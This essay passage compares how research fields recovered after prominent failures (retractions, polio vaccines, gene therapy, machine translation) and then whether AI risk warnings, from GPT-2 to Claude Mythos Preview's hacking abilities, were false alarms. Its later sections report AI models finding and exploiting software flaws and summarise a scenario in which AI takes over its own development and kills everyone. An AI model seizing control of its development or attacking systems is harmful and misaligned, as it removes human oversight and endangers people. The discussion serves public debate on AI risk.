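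The effects also lasted for different lengths of time. Americans' use of influenza vaccine returned to normal within a year, but Congress was still mocking the swine flu campaign two years after its launch. In France the consequences took longer to appear. A two-year pause in buying FFP2 masks probably seemed safe in 2012, when the country still had about 500 million. Few people outside the health ministry noticed that the pause had become permanent until hospitals needed the masks in 2020.

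## Research fields after a conspicuous early failure

Research fields are easier to compare than governments, because there are thousands of them and a public failure affects only a few at a time. Few governments have had enough disease scares to show how a false alarm changes their behaviour.

After four well-known failures, recovery took from a few months to about 25 years. The amount of harm does not explain the difference. In 1955 a contaminated polio vaccine disabled 200 American children, yet vaccination resumed the same year. Two polio vaccine trials in 1935 did far less harm, but 17 years passed before Jonas Salk began testing his vaccine on people.

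### The neighbours of retracted papers

The best statistical evidence is the retraction study by Azoulay and colleagues, which compared papers closely related to retracted ones (their neighbours) with the papers printed immediately before and after each neighbour in the same journal. The retracted papers came from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Professional indexers assigned the keywords used to identify neighbours, so authors could not influence which papers counted as related. Azoulay and colleagues excluded any neighbour that shared an author with the retracted paper, because it might suffer from the personal connection.

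Citations to neighbours and controls followed similar trends before the retraction, so the affected fields were probably not already in decline. Azoulay and colleagues then sorted the retractions by what each implied about the results.

| State of the results | Typical reason for retraction | Retracted papers | Change in the paper's own citations | Change in neighbours' citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
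| Still valid | Plagiarism, or a journal printing a paper twice | 202 | −38% | No clear change |
| Doubtful | Other researchers could not repeat the result | 289 | −66% | −8.7% |
| Worthless | Invented data or a ruinous mistake | 589 | −73% | −6.2% |

We would expect this pattern if scientists were looking for a shared cause of failure. The differences among papers related to the worthless retracted ones also fit this explanation. Related papers that had cited the retracted work lost about 15% of their citations, while those from the same period that had not cited it showed no clear loss. Older papers that the retracted work had cited gained about 6%, perhaps because researchers who stayed in the field returned to earlier findings.

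Some results fit less well and suggest that some scientists were protecting their reputations. Among the worthless papers, neighbours of fraudulent ones lost 7.8% of their citations, while neighbours of those with honest mistakes had no measurable loss. Academics cited the neighbours of worthless papers 5.3% less, but scientists in companies cited them only 0.6% less, a drop indistinguishable from zero. Academics also hardly reduced their citations to neighbours that a patent had cited.

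New work fell much more than citations did. The published estimates imply that after a paper was retracted because its results were worthless, about 27% fewer new papers appeared on its topic than in comparable fields, and funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was about 74% lower. Both losses grew over time, with no sign of recovery.

The funding figure does not show that NIH turned against these fields. Azoulay and colleagues counted a grant only if it led to a paper on the topic within three years, so a grant would count as lost if the scientist kept it but switched topics. Some of the missing papers may also be ones that the researchers at fault would have written. The damage was greater when the person at fault was the first author, usually a junior scientist, and these first authors were less likely than senior authors to publish in the field again.

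Prominence may make the damage worse. Papers on topics related to the most-cited retracted papers lost 8.0% of their citations, compared with 3.9% for those related to other retracted papers, but this difference could be due to chance. The difference between busy and quiet fields was clearer. Related papers lost about 14% of their citations in fields where many papers had appeared shortly before the retraction, compared with 3% elsewhere. Scientists in a busy field probably find it easier to move to a nearby topic, and they have more competitors watching what they cite.

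How much researchers lose by leaving a field depends on what remains to be found there. Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, fraudulently reported spectacular results with transistors made from organic materials. Later work suggested that the effect he claimed was impossible with those materials, so researchers who abandoned them lost little. But after Hwang Woo-suk's stem-cell fraud in South Korea, scientists also avoided some of his lesser claims, and in late 2007 a Harvard team showed that these contained useful clues to another way of producing embryonic stem cells. The Harvard result suggests that the fraud delayed the field rather than ending it, although *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) describes it as "a fatal blow" to the whole field.

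### The polio vaccines of 1935

In 1934 Americans began holding "Birthday Balls", dances in honour of President Franklin Roosevelt that raised money to fight polio. Some of the money went to researchers, and in 1935 two of them tested vaccines on thousands of people. Maurice Brodie in New York used poliovirus killed with formaldehyde, while John Kolmer in Philadelphia used live virus weakened with a chemical.

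Invention & Technology's *The Making Of The Polio Vaccine* reports that about 9,000 people received Brodie's vaccine and 12,000 received Kolmer's. By December, James Leake of the US Public Health Service had reported 12 cases of polio, six of them fatal, among people who had received one of the two vaccines. *Vaccines on Trial* (2014) quotes Kolmer as reporting nine cases among 10,725 people who had received his vaccine. Kolmer had hoped that long adaptation to monkeys had made his virus harmless to humans, but he now considered both vaccines too dangerous to use.

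The evidence against Brodie's vaccine was weaker. According to the magazine Distillations, only one of 7,000 recipients caught polio, but nobody could tell how well the vaccine worked. *Pearl Kendrick, Grace Eldering, and the Pertussis Vaccine* cites these two trials as examples of the lack of accepted standards for testing vaccines in the field. Without a sound comparison group, researchers struggled to tell whether a vaccine had caused a case, failed to prevent it or had nothing to do with it.

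At a meeting of the American Public Health Association, Leake questioned Brodie's findings and called Kolmer a murderer. Within a month, New York City barred Brodie from continuing his research, according to *The tragic story of a Canadian vaccine trailblazer*, in Maclean's. Brodie spent his last three years as a pathologist in Detroit and died in 1939. Distillations reports that vaccine development was put on hold and that the episode was still fresh in people's minds when Salk began work in the late 1940s.

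The failure ended one kind of experiment and a promising career, but donations to fight polio grew. *Polio*, a history from the American Association of Immunologists, reports that the 1938 Birthday Ball raised $1.5 million. By 1945 the March of Dimes, the campaign of a new polio foundation that Roosevelt had set up, was raising nearly $19 million a year. From 1935 to 1960, scientists studied polio more than any other human virus except influenza.

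The lack of a better method probably explains most of the 17-year interval. Researchers depended on living animals to grow poliovirus until 1949, when John Enders, Thomas Weller and Frederick Robbins found how to grow it in laboratory cultures. *Antiviral Inactivated Vaccines* concludes that killed-virus vaccines made significant progress only after this technique became available. Scientists in 1935 also did not know that poliovirus has three types or that a vaccine had to protect against all of them.

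Salk began human trials in 1952, only three years after the discovery. If fear left over from 1935 had been the main obstacle, it should have delayed researchers for longer once they had the new technique. That fear may still have discouraged small, careful trials in the 1940s, but those trials would have used much the same materials as Brodie's and might not have brought a working vaccine any closer.

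Salk killed his virus with formaldehyde, as Brodie had. Brodie's vaccine was unproven in 1935, but that did not mean a killed-virus vaccine could never work. AAI's *Polio Vaccine* (2026) describes how Salk tested his vaccine in stages, first in monkeys, then in small groups near Pittsburgh to see whether they produced antibodies, and then in 15,000 children to find the best schedule. Thomas Francis led the full field trial in 1954, the largest vaccine trial until then.

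### The Cutter vaccine of 1955

In April 1955, after the field trial had succeeded, Cutter Laboratories in California received a licence to make Salk's vaccine. Some of its batches contained live virus. *Vaccine Hesitancy* reports that 120,000 children received the contaminated vaccine. About 70,000 developed mild polio, 200 were left permanently disabled and ten died. *Past and Present Vaccinations in Sweden* gives 40,000 cases but the same numbers for paralysis and deaths.

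*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* records that Cutter's vaccine came off the market on 27 April. Fewer people then sought vaccination, but the interruption was short. Americans used the killed vaccine widely for the rest of the decade, and in Sweden, Sven Gard's killed vaccine went into use for infants in 1957.

Investigators could trace the harm to particular batches, so it was possible to withdraw those and keep the rest of the programme. In *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Paul Offit's book on the disaster, Treanor (2006) attributes it to several factors, including a process for killing the virus that the manufacturers did not fully understand. Other companies used the same process, so removing one company's vaccine would not have been enough without better production and testing. *Exploring the Development of Vaccine Platforms* credits the incident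 with stronger rules for developing and releasing vaccines.

The two polio episodes are useful to compare because they involved the same disease and the same country, and fear of polio was intense in both periods. In 1955, a very large trial had just shown that Salk's vaccine prevented polio when properly made, so the accident that year was strong evidence about production but weak evidence about the vaccine itself. In 1935, nobody had comparable evidence for either vaccine, so there was little reason to expect a cleaner batch to work.

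Parents were also still willing to take risks to protect their children from polio after the earlier failure. In the early 1950s, before Salk's vaccine existed, researchers enrolled more than 55,000 healthy children in a trial of gamma globulin, a blood product that they hoped would prevent paralysis. Mawdsley (2017) reports in *The clinical trials on gamma globulin for polio* that more families came to the clinics than the researchers had expected.

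The Cutter incident left some distrust. *Vaccine Hesitancy* describes it as the groundwork for later distrust of the pharmaceutical industry, which could have harmed other vaccines without visibly slowing this one. But parents still accepted a live-virus vaccine. In 1961, six years after live virus accidentally left in Cutter's vaccine had paralysed children, regulators licensed Albert Sabin's oral polio vaccine, which was made from weakened live virus. It replaced Salk's vaccine. It was also cheaper to deliver, and people without medical training could give it.

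### Gene therapy after 1999

Gene therapy treats a disease by putting a working gene into a patient's cells, usually with a modified virus called a *vector*. When trials began in the late 1980s, advocates expected that in less than a decade it would treat diseases caused by a single faulty gene, according to *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches*.

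In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a liver disorder, volunteered for a gene therapy trial, hoping to help others with the disease. Four days after treatment he died from a severe immune reaction to the adenovirus used as the vector. Scientists then considered adenoviruses reasonably safe, but *CRISPR Gene Therapy* notes that two monkeys in earlier tests had developed a similar pattern of fatal liver damage.

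Gelsinger's death damaged trust in the people supervising research as well as in the vector. In 2001 his father, Paul, wrote that research volunteers want, above all, a system they can trust (quoted in *Why too much biomedical research is often undeserving of the public's trust*). A new vector alone could not provide such a system. *Gene therapy* lists staff training and basic operating procedures among the problems the case exposed.

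A second failure soon followed in a different kind of trial. Doctors had used retroviruses, which insert genes into a cell's DNA, to treat children born almost without an immune system. The treatment worked, but five of the children eventually developed leukaemia because the inserted gene had activated a cancer gene, and one of them died.

American regulators responded narrowly. *DNA as Therapeutics* reports that in January 2003, after the second case of leukaemia, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halted trials that used retroviral vectors in blood stem cells. It consulted its advisers in February about safeguards for patients with life-threatening diseases, and eased the ban in April. The ban did not cover trials that used other vectors or other cells.

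*Biological Barriers* says that the deaths and leukaemias "basically brought the development" of gene therapies to a halt. This is hard to take literally, because *Gene therapies development* (Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues, 2017) counted 2,335 trials worldwide between 1989 and 2015, an average of about 86 a year, although the number did not rise steadily. Treatments were still slow to reach patients. European regulators approved their first gene therapy in 2012, 13 years after Gelsinger's death and more than 20 years after the first trials.

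It is unclear how much of the wait for an approved treatment was due to Gelsinger's death. The leukaemia cases began three years later and gave researchers a separate reason for caution. Gene therapy was also harder than its advocates had predicted, and might have missed their ten-year forecast even if nobody had died. The treatment approved in 2012 used a third kind of vector, an adeno-associated virus, so its success is weak evidence that researchers were wrong to hesitate over the first two. A fall in funding after 1999 would be better evidence of lost trust than a long wait for approval, which can have many causes.

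### Machine translation after the ALPAC report

In the 1950s the US government began paying researchers to make computers translate Russian scientific papers. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM publicly demonstrated machine translation on a small set of carefully chosen sentences. Ten years later the main sponsors, the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, wanted an outside opinion on whether to continue. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) delivered its opinion in November 1966.

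ALPAC (1966) found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Its argument was largely economic. The Air Force used a computer and human editors to translate Russian for $36 per 1,000 words. Contractors charged $33 for the same work without a computer, and a government translation service charged $16 per 1,000 English words for better results. That service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. The committee also suggested that heavy users of Russian papers could learn to read them in Russian.

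Hutchins writes in *ALPAC* (1996) that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation research for about 20 years. For a long time afterwards, he writes, an interest in the subject was "something to keep quiet about". Slocum's *A Survey of Machine Translation* (1985) counts three government-funded projects left in the United States by 1973 and none by late 1975.

Some of the funding had ended before the ALPAC report appeared, so the report could not have caused those losses. Nelson (1967) noted in *Science* that sponsors had grown more pessimistic over the previous four or five years and had reduced their funding. Georgetown's project, which the CIA had largely paid for, received nothing after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964.

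The grant records in ALPAC's appendix complicate this account. NSF's research grants rose from $0.65 million in 1961 to $1.49 million in 1964. They fell to $0.54 million in 1965, while the committee was still at work, though the list may not cover the whole year. These annual totals are rough because many of the grants lasted several years and some paid for general linguistics. They suggest that NSF was still expanding its support after the CIA withdrew from Georgetown. ALPAC therefore seems to have led other sponsors to follow the CIA after it lost confidence.

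The clearest evidence of spillover concerns research that the ALPAC committee wanted to protect. The committee recommended supporting computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science in its own right. Its chairman, John Pierce, proposed $2.5 million to $3 million a year for four or five research centres. Another survey, Slocum (1985), reports that funding for long-term research in the field fell instead. Sponsors may have missed the committee's distinction between computational linguistics and machine translation, or welcomed a reason to save money. Either way, the loss went further than the committee's findings justified.

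ALPAC also judged the technology by a narrow set of needs. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists regularly used unedited computer translations of Russian papers. Nobody there liked the grammar, but the translations arrived much sooner than human ones. The laboratory was still using the Georgetown system in 1979. Hutchins faults ALPAC for considering only the needs of the American government and ignoring those of international business.

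Some sponsors outside the United States made their own decisions and kept funding machine translation. A French team at Grenoble translated 400,000 words of Russian mathematics and physics between 1967 and 1971. By 1985 the Japanese and European governments were heavily subsidising machine translation, while the American government paid for none. Slocum also mentions cancellations abroad after 1966, so ALPAC did have some influence there.

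By 1992 the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, was funding three groups. Language Industry Monitor (1992) reports that two of them, at IBM and Dragon Systems, relied partly on statistics. White (1993) explains that IBM's system learned from a very large collection of Canadian parliamentary debates in French and English, rather than depending on rules written by linguists. American funding thus returned with a method that the projects of the 1960s had not used.

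### What the recoveries had in common

The table compares the conditions that might have helped or delayed recovery. The times measure different events, so they are only a rough guide.

| | Polio vaccines, 1935 | Cutter vaccine, 1955 | Gene therapy, 1999 | Machine translation, 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could investigators isolate the fault? | No, the trials were too poorly controlled | Mostly, to certain batches | Partly, to particular vectors | No, the output was poor in general |
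| Was a different method ready? | No, cell culture came in 1949 | Better production and testing were enough | Other vectors existed but needed years of work | No, statistical systems came much later |
| Did one sponsor control the money? | One charity was dominant | No, several companies made vaccine | No, teams in many countries ran trials | Yes, three federal agencies acted together |
| How strong was demand? | Very strong | Very strong | Strong for diseases without good treatments | Weak among the main sponsors |
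| Had advocates overpromised? | Yes, they vaccinated thousands on thin evidence | Yes, about safety | Yes, they expected treatments within a decade | Yes, after the 1954 demonstration |
| Time to recovery | 17 years to Salk's human trials | Less than a year | 13 years to the first European approval | About 25 years to a new federal programme |

Overpromising occurred in all four cases, so it cannot explain why some recoveries were faster than others. It may still have made each setback worse, since a failure lowers confidence more when people expected success. Georgetown's director admitted to Nelson that exaggerated claims had soured many people on machine translation, and in the same interview predicted freely usable translation within four or five years.

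Having a remedy ready seems to have mattered more. Vaccination resumed quickly in 1955 because manufacturers could fix the process and already had proof that the vaccine worked. In the other three cases, progress resumed with a new technique. This suggests that the long pauses were due less to distrust than to the lack of a promising technique, although distrust can also slow the search for one.

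When one funder controls a field, a single bad report can end most of the work if that funder has a cheaper way to reach the same goal. The agencies that paid for machine translation only wanted to read Russian, and they could hire human translators for less. Roosevelt's polio charity also dominated its field, but its purpose was to fight polio, so a failed vaccine gave it a reason to look for a better one.

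Americans feared polio throughout the 17 years before Salk's trials, so strong demand did not guarantee a quick recovery, but it probably kept money coming in while scientists looked for a method. Machine translation had no comparable demand until international companies began to need large amounts of technical translation. By 1984 computers were translating about half a million pages a year, and some companies were funding their own research.

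Four cases cannot show which condition was decisive, because several changed at once. ALPAC's field had a powerful group of sponsors, weak demand and no better method, and any of these might have delayed its recovery. The comparison between 1935 and 1955 is the most informative because demand was similar, but medicine had also advanced in the 20 years between them.

### Forgotten failures and justified pauses

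People remember these cases partly because the consequences were dramatic. Fields that absorbed a failure without much trouble did not become famous examples, nor did fields that disappeared for good. Azoulay and colleagues avoided much of this bias in their retraction study by including nearly every retraction in a large index, and they found that the usual loss of citations was small. The famous cases therefore probably exaggerate the effect of an ordinary failure, although a single retracted paper is also a much smaller event than a national vaccination campaign.

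A less famous vaccine failure had a much longer aftermath than any of the four. In 1965 researchers gave children an experimental vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of serious lung infections in infants. The vaccine was made by killing the virus with formaldehyde, the chemical Salk had used. *Exploring the Development of Vaccine Platforms* reports that 65% of the vaccinated children later caught RSV and that 80% of those needed hospital treatment. The cause was the vaccine's effect on the body rather than a bad batch, so stricter factory inspections could not have made it safe. Regulators did not approve an RSV vaccine until 2023.

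Some loss of support is also a correct response to evidence. Hutchins agrees that translations in the 1960s were poor and did not justify the government's spending. In *The Future of MT* (1976), Troike considered ALPAC's conclusion unfair but called the funding cut "timely", because the existing programmes had largely exhausted what computers and linguistics could then offer. As director of the Center for Applied Linguistics, Troike had an interest in seeing the field funded, which makes this concession somewhat more credible.

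Whether support returns once the original objection no longer applies can help distinguish a correct judgement from lingering distrust. Support for polio vaccine research did return, and human trials resumed three years after Enders's team solved the problem of growing the virus. Support for machine translation was slower to return. Troike believed in 1976 that ten years of progress had made much better systems possible, yet a project at Berkeley had just been cut back for lack of funds, and federal money remained largely absent for another 15 years. Troike may have been too optimistic, since the programme that eventually followed relied partly on new statistical methods. But Japanese and European sponsors saw enough promise to pay for research during the same period.

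Gene therapy and polio vaccine trials improved because researchers studied earlier failures and ran better experiments. A pause can give researchers time to correct mistakes, but this work does not require everyone to stop. *Gene therapy* credits the lessons of the early deaths and leukaemias with continuous improvements in later treatments. Salk's staged trials were far more careful than those of 1935, and Mawdsley notes that the gamma globulin study also influenced their design. In Michigan in the 1930s, while work on a polio vaccine was on hold, Pearl Kendrick and Grace Eldering were testing a vaccine against whooping cough. They matched each vaccinated child with an unvaccinated child of the same age, sex and district, and sent nurses to record who fell ill.

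## AI warnings accused of crying wolf

OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared misuse, then released the full model that November. In April 2026 Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at breaking into computers. Two months later Anthropic released a version with safeguards to the public. Critics have used the GPT-2 case to discredit the Mythos case, and both to discredit warnings that AI could wipe out humanity.

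Outside testers confirmed much of what Anthropic claimed about Mythos, whereas OpenAI had little evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous, so the two cases are less alike than the critics suggest. Prominent people who warn of extinction from AI seem to have made very few predictions with specific dates that have already failed. Public concern about AI has lasted, and governments are acting on some of the warnings, but neither fact shows how much people trust those who gave them.

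### What OpenAI claimed about GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, fake social-media posts and automate spam. It released a much smaller model and withheld the full one.

OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, so it expected only to gain time for discussion. The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which later accounts attribute to OpenAI.

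The evidence was mainly test scores and hand-picked samples. On familiar subjects the model wrote reasonable text about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. EFF, a digital-rights group, thought the release strategy could have been much better and pointed to the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for releasing the model, without claiming to settle the question. Some AI researchers considered the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

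Some developers followed OpenAI's example. According to an OpenAI timeline, the company Hugging Face decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, and the makers of GROVER, a similar model, kept their larger versions private.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, with a larger model each time. When it published the full model in November, it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People in a Cornell University survey had rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave a version half the size. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that they could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

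Misuse of GPT-2 was possible, but OpenAI had found little sign of it by the time it released the full model. The delayed release probably doesn't explain this, because other groups had released larger models by then. On this evidence, the warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm, though a mild one, since OpenAI had never said misuse was likely. Nine months with GPT-2 also could not test OpenAI's view that misuse would become more likely as models wrote more reliably.

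The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that staged release did not catch on. Companies instead tested their models, added safeguards and then released them. The reaction to GPT-2 may have made withholding a model look foolish, but companies with products to sell had enough reason to release their models anyway.

### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

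Anthropic predicted that other developers would soon have similar models, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. It gave access to 11 partners, including Microsoft and Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but said it aimed to offer models of the same class widely once it had better safeguards.

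Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report it published that day, concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, so the company was not warning of an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic added in a footnote that its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model.

Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic had evidence that outsiders could check. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had early access to Mythos Preview. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's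 previous best model.

The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Mythos Preview failed a separate simulation of an attack on industrial equipment. It later passed that one too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

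Software maintainers had noticed a change even before the announcement. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that AI-generated security reports had been laughably bad until they suddenly became good. The AI scientist Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction to Mythos as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. If he is right, Anthropic exaggerated how special Mythos was, but the danger to software was no smaller, and withholding one model would do less to contain it.

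In a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as serious. Reviewers, nearly all of them from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that about 91% were real but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. The false-alarm ratio was therefore 9% or 38%, depending on whether a real but minor flaw counts as a false alarm. Both figures are far below the ratio for American tornado warnings.

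### How critics used GPT-2 against Mythos

The May update also said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted users could access. When someone asks Fable 5 for help with certain cyber, biology or chemistry tasks, the system passes the request to a weaker model.

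In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this a seven-year-old routine of "Scare, hype, release." He noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped write the GPT-2 announcement. He added that the world had not ended and that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the Mythos announcement.

Marcus is right that some of the same people were involved, and they could have caused exaggeration in both cases. But Anthropic had not predicted the end of the world, and it had said in April that it planned to release similar models with safeguards. The 18 days are harder to explain. The safeguards may have been nearly ready in May, in which case the update was misleading, or Anthropic may have lowered its standard. Axios reports that the company tested Fable 5 internally and with outside attackers before the release,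 and deliberately made the filters too cautious at first.

A false alarm about GPT-2 gave people a reason to check Anthropic's claims, and they did. The company's record mattered much less after the AI Security Institute ran its own tests and maintainers confirmed the flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the developer Simon Willison judged the security risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off, although he also thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to create buzz.

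The GPT-2 case does not seem to have swayed many people who were undecided about Mythos. Marcus had told readers in April not to panic, so the case gave him an argument for a view he already held. Governments took the new models seriously. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Officials may have had several motives, but the order is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments had learned from GPT-2 to ignore such warnings.

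### Whether the Mythos warning was right

Anthropic's prediction that similar models would soon appear came true quickly. According to The Decoder, the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that AI's hacking skills were doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend.

The number of known software flaws also rose sharply. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, reports that the number published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. The records do not show whether AI found them. The number of flaws most urgently needing repair had hardly grown, which suggests that many of the additional flaws were not very dangerous. But the median time between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first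 half of 2026.

Within six days in November, Microsoft's office software went down for nearly 24 hours, aviation authorities grounded every flight in the United States for more than four hours, customers of two large banks could not access their money, and the National Security Agency lost its classified internal network. When Lichtenberg wrote, no company or agency had called any of these failures an attack. Microsoft traced its outage to a bug in a July update, and the transport secretary blamed the grounding on a contractor replacing copper wiring.

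The warning may have contributed to some of these failures. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, relays a Washington Sun report that bank executives and security officials had told Congress that rushed repairs of flaws found by AI were overloading old systems. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, also attribute most of the failures to attempts to secure systems against future attacks. That would make the outages a side effect of the precaution, like the cases of paralysis after the 1976 influenza vaccine. However, the official explanation for the grounded flights does not fit this account.

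VandeHei and Allen interviewed more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and security, all of whom expected constant and highly disruptive cyberattacks over the following 18 months. The investment firm Bridgewater put the chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year at one in three. If no such attack comes, some people will call the warning a false alarm and others will say the repairs prevented it. Comparing organisations that made the repairs with those that did not would help show who is right, as it did for the year-2000 bug.

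### Predictions, proposals and slogans

More broadly, critics accuse people who fear an AI catastrophe of repeatedly predicting one that never comes. In late 2024, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose told a conference that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world.

Some of those advocates had foreseen the problem. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Some worried at the time that this campaign had succeeded too early, and that if 2028 arrived without a catastrophe, the politicians who had spoken up would look silly just as the danger was becoming acute. Others replied that AI would keep producing impressive results, so few people would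 conclude that the warnings had been baseless. One person who doubted this expected the public to enjoy the benefits, see little harm and decide that the "doomers" had slowed down something wonderful. So far AI has advanced quickly and attention to its dangers has grown, but 2028 is more than a year away.

Roose's complaint depends on failed predictions, which are hard to find. Around the time he spoke, one AI safety advocate asked on Twitter for specific predictions of catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none that qualified. Critics who had accused others of crying wolf in articles and posts had not cited any either. The advocate's informal search could easily have missed examples, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and most of the advocate's followers shared the concern about AI.

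The replies did include proposals that looked too strict in hindsight. In 2023 The Future Society, a research organisation, suggested that any model trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ calculations should be subject to outside audits, tight security and a commitment to withdraw it if it proved untrustworthy. Meta had already trained a model above the lower limit, Llama 2, and let anyone download it, with no catastrophe. The closest to a failed prediction was one reply's report that StopAI, a small protest group, had once claimed that any model above 10²³ calculations risked causing extinction. The advocate could not confirm this.

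Critics often treat a demand for regulation as a prediction that disaster will follow without it. Under the cost–loss rule, regulation can be worthwhile even when disaster is unlikely. Supporters still have to show that it is worth the cost, and a threshold that covers many harmless models makes it more expensive.

| Statement | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will surpass humans in 5 to 20 years (Geoffrey Hinton, 2023) | Dated prediction | No such AI by 2043 |
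| People could use GPT-2 for spam and fake news (OpenAI, 2019) | Warning of possible harm | Little misuse once similar models were easy to get |
| Models above 10²³ calculations need strict rules (The Future Society, 2023) | Precautionary proposal | A cost greater than the harm it could be expected to prevent |
| "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) | Slogan | A superintelligence that leaves people alive |

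Slogans probably do the most damage to credibility, because people remember them without the dates or probabilities behind them. For example, the title of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made a plausible early date sound like a firm forecast. In the scenario, AI takes over its own development during 2027, and in one of the two endings, AI later kills everyone.

The authors' group, the AI Futures Project, has since moved its forecasts in both directions. In December 2025 it published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model had. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, sharply shortened the forecasts. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author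 with the earliest forecast gave such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Someone who merely postpones a failed prophecy only moves the date later. The group made its latest change mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one company, which other people can dispute. The new forecast will also be easy to check by the end of 2027, although a slowdown would give the group an excuse for missing it. If the forecast fails without a slowdown, the group should lose some credibility as forecasters of AI's abilities.

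### The dispute over Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

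Two days later, Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the posts' audience at 100 million people. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that the posts had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's posts on leaving OpenAI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

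Coxon made a claim about what his colleagues believed, and Hubinger's reply immediately supported it. Testing whether those beliefs are correct is much harder. Suppose someone thinks Hubinger's figure, taken as 10%, and a sceptic's near-zero estimate are equally likely to be right. After ten safe years, that person should still give Hubinger a 47% chance of having been right.

Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted the first claim, writing that Coxon had shown what many people at the two companies were thinking. He rejected the second, writing that he saw less reason to trust their expertise outside their technical work and had never seen a sophisticated account of how a hostile superintelligence would kill every human. He also argued that a decade of such warnings had mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful.

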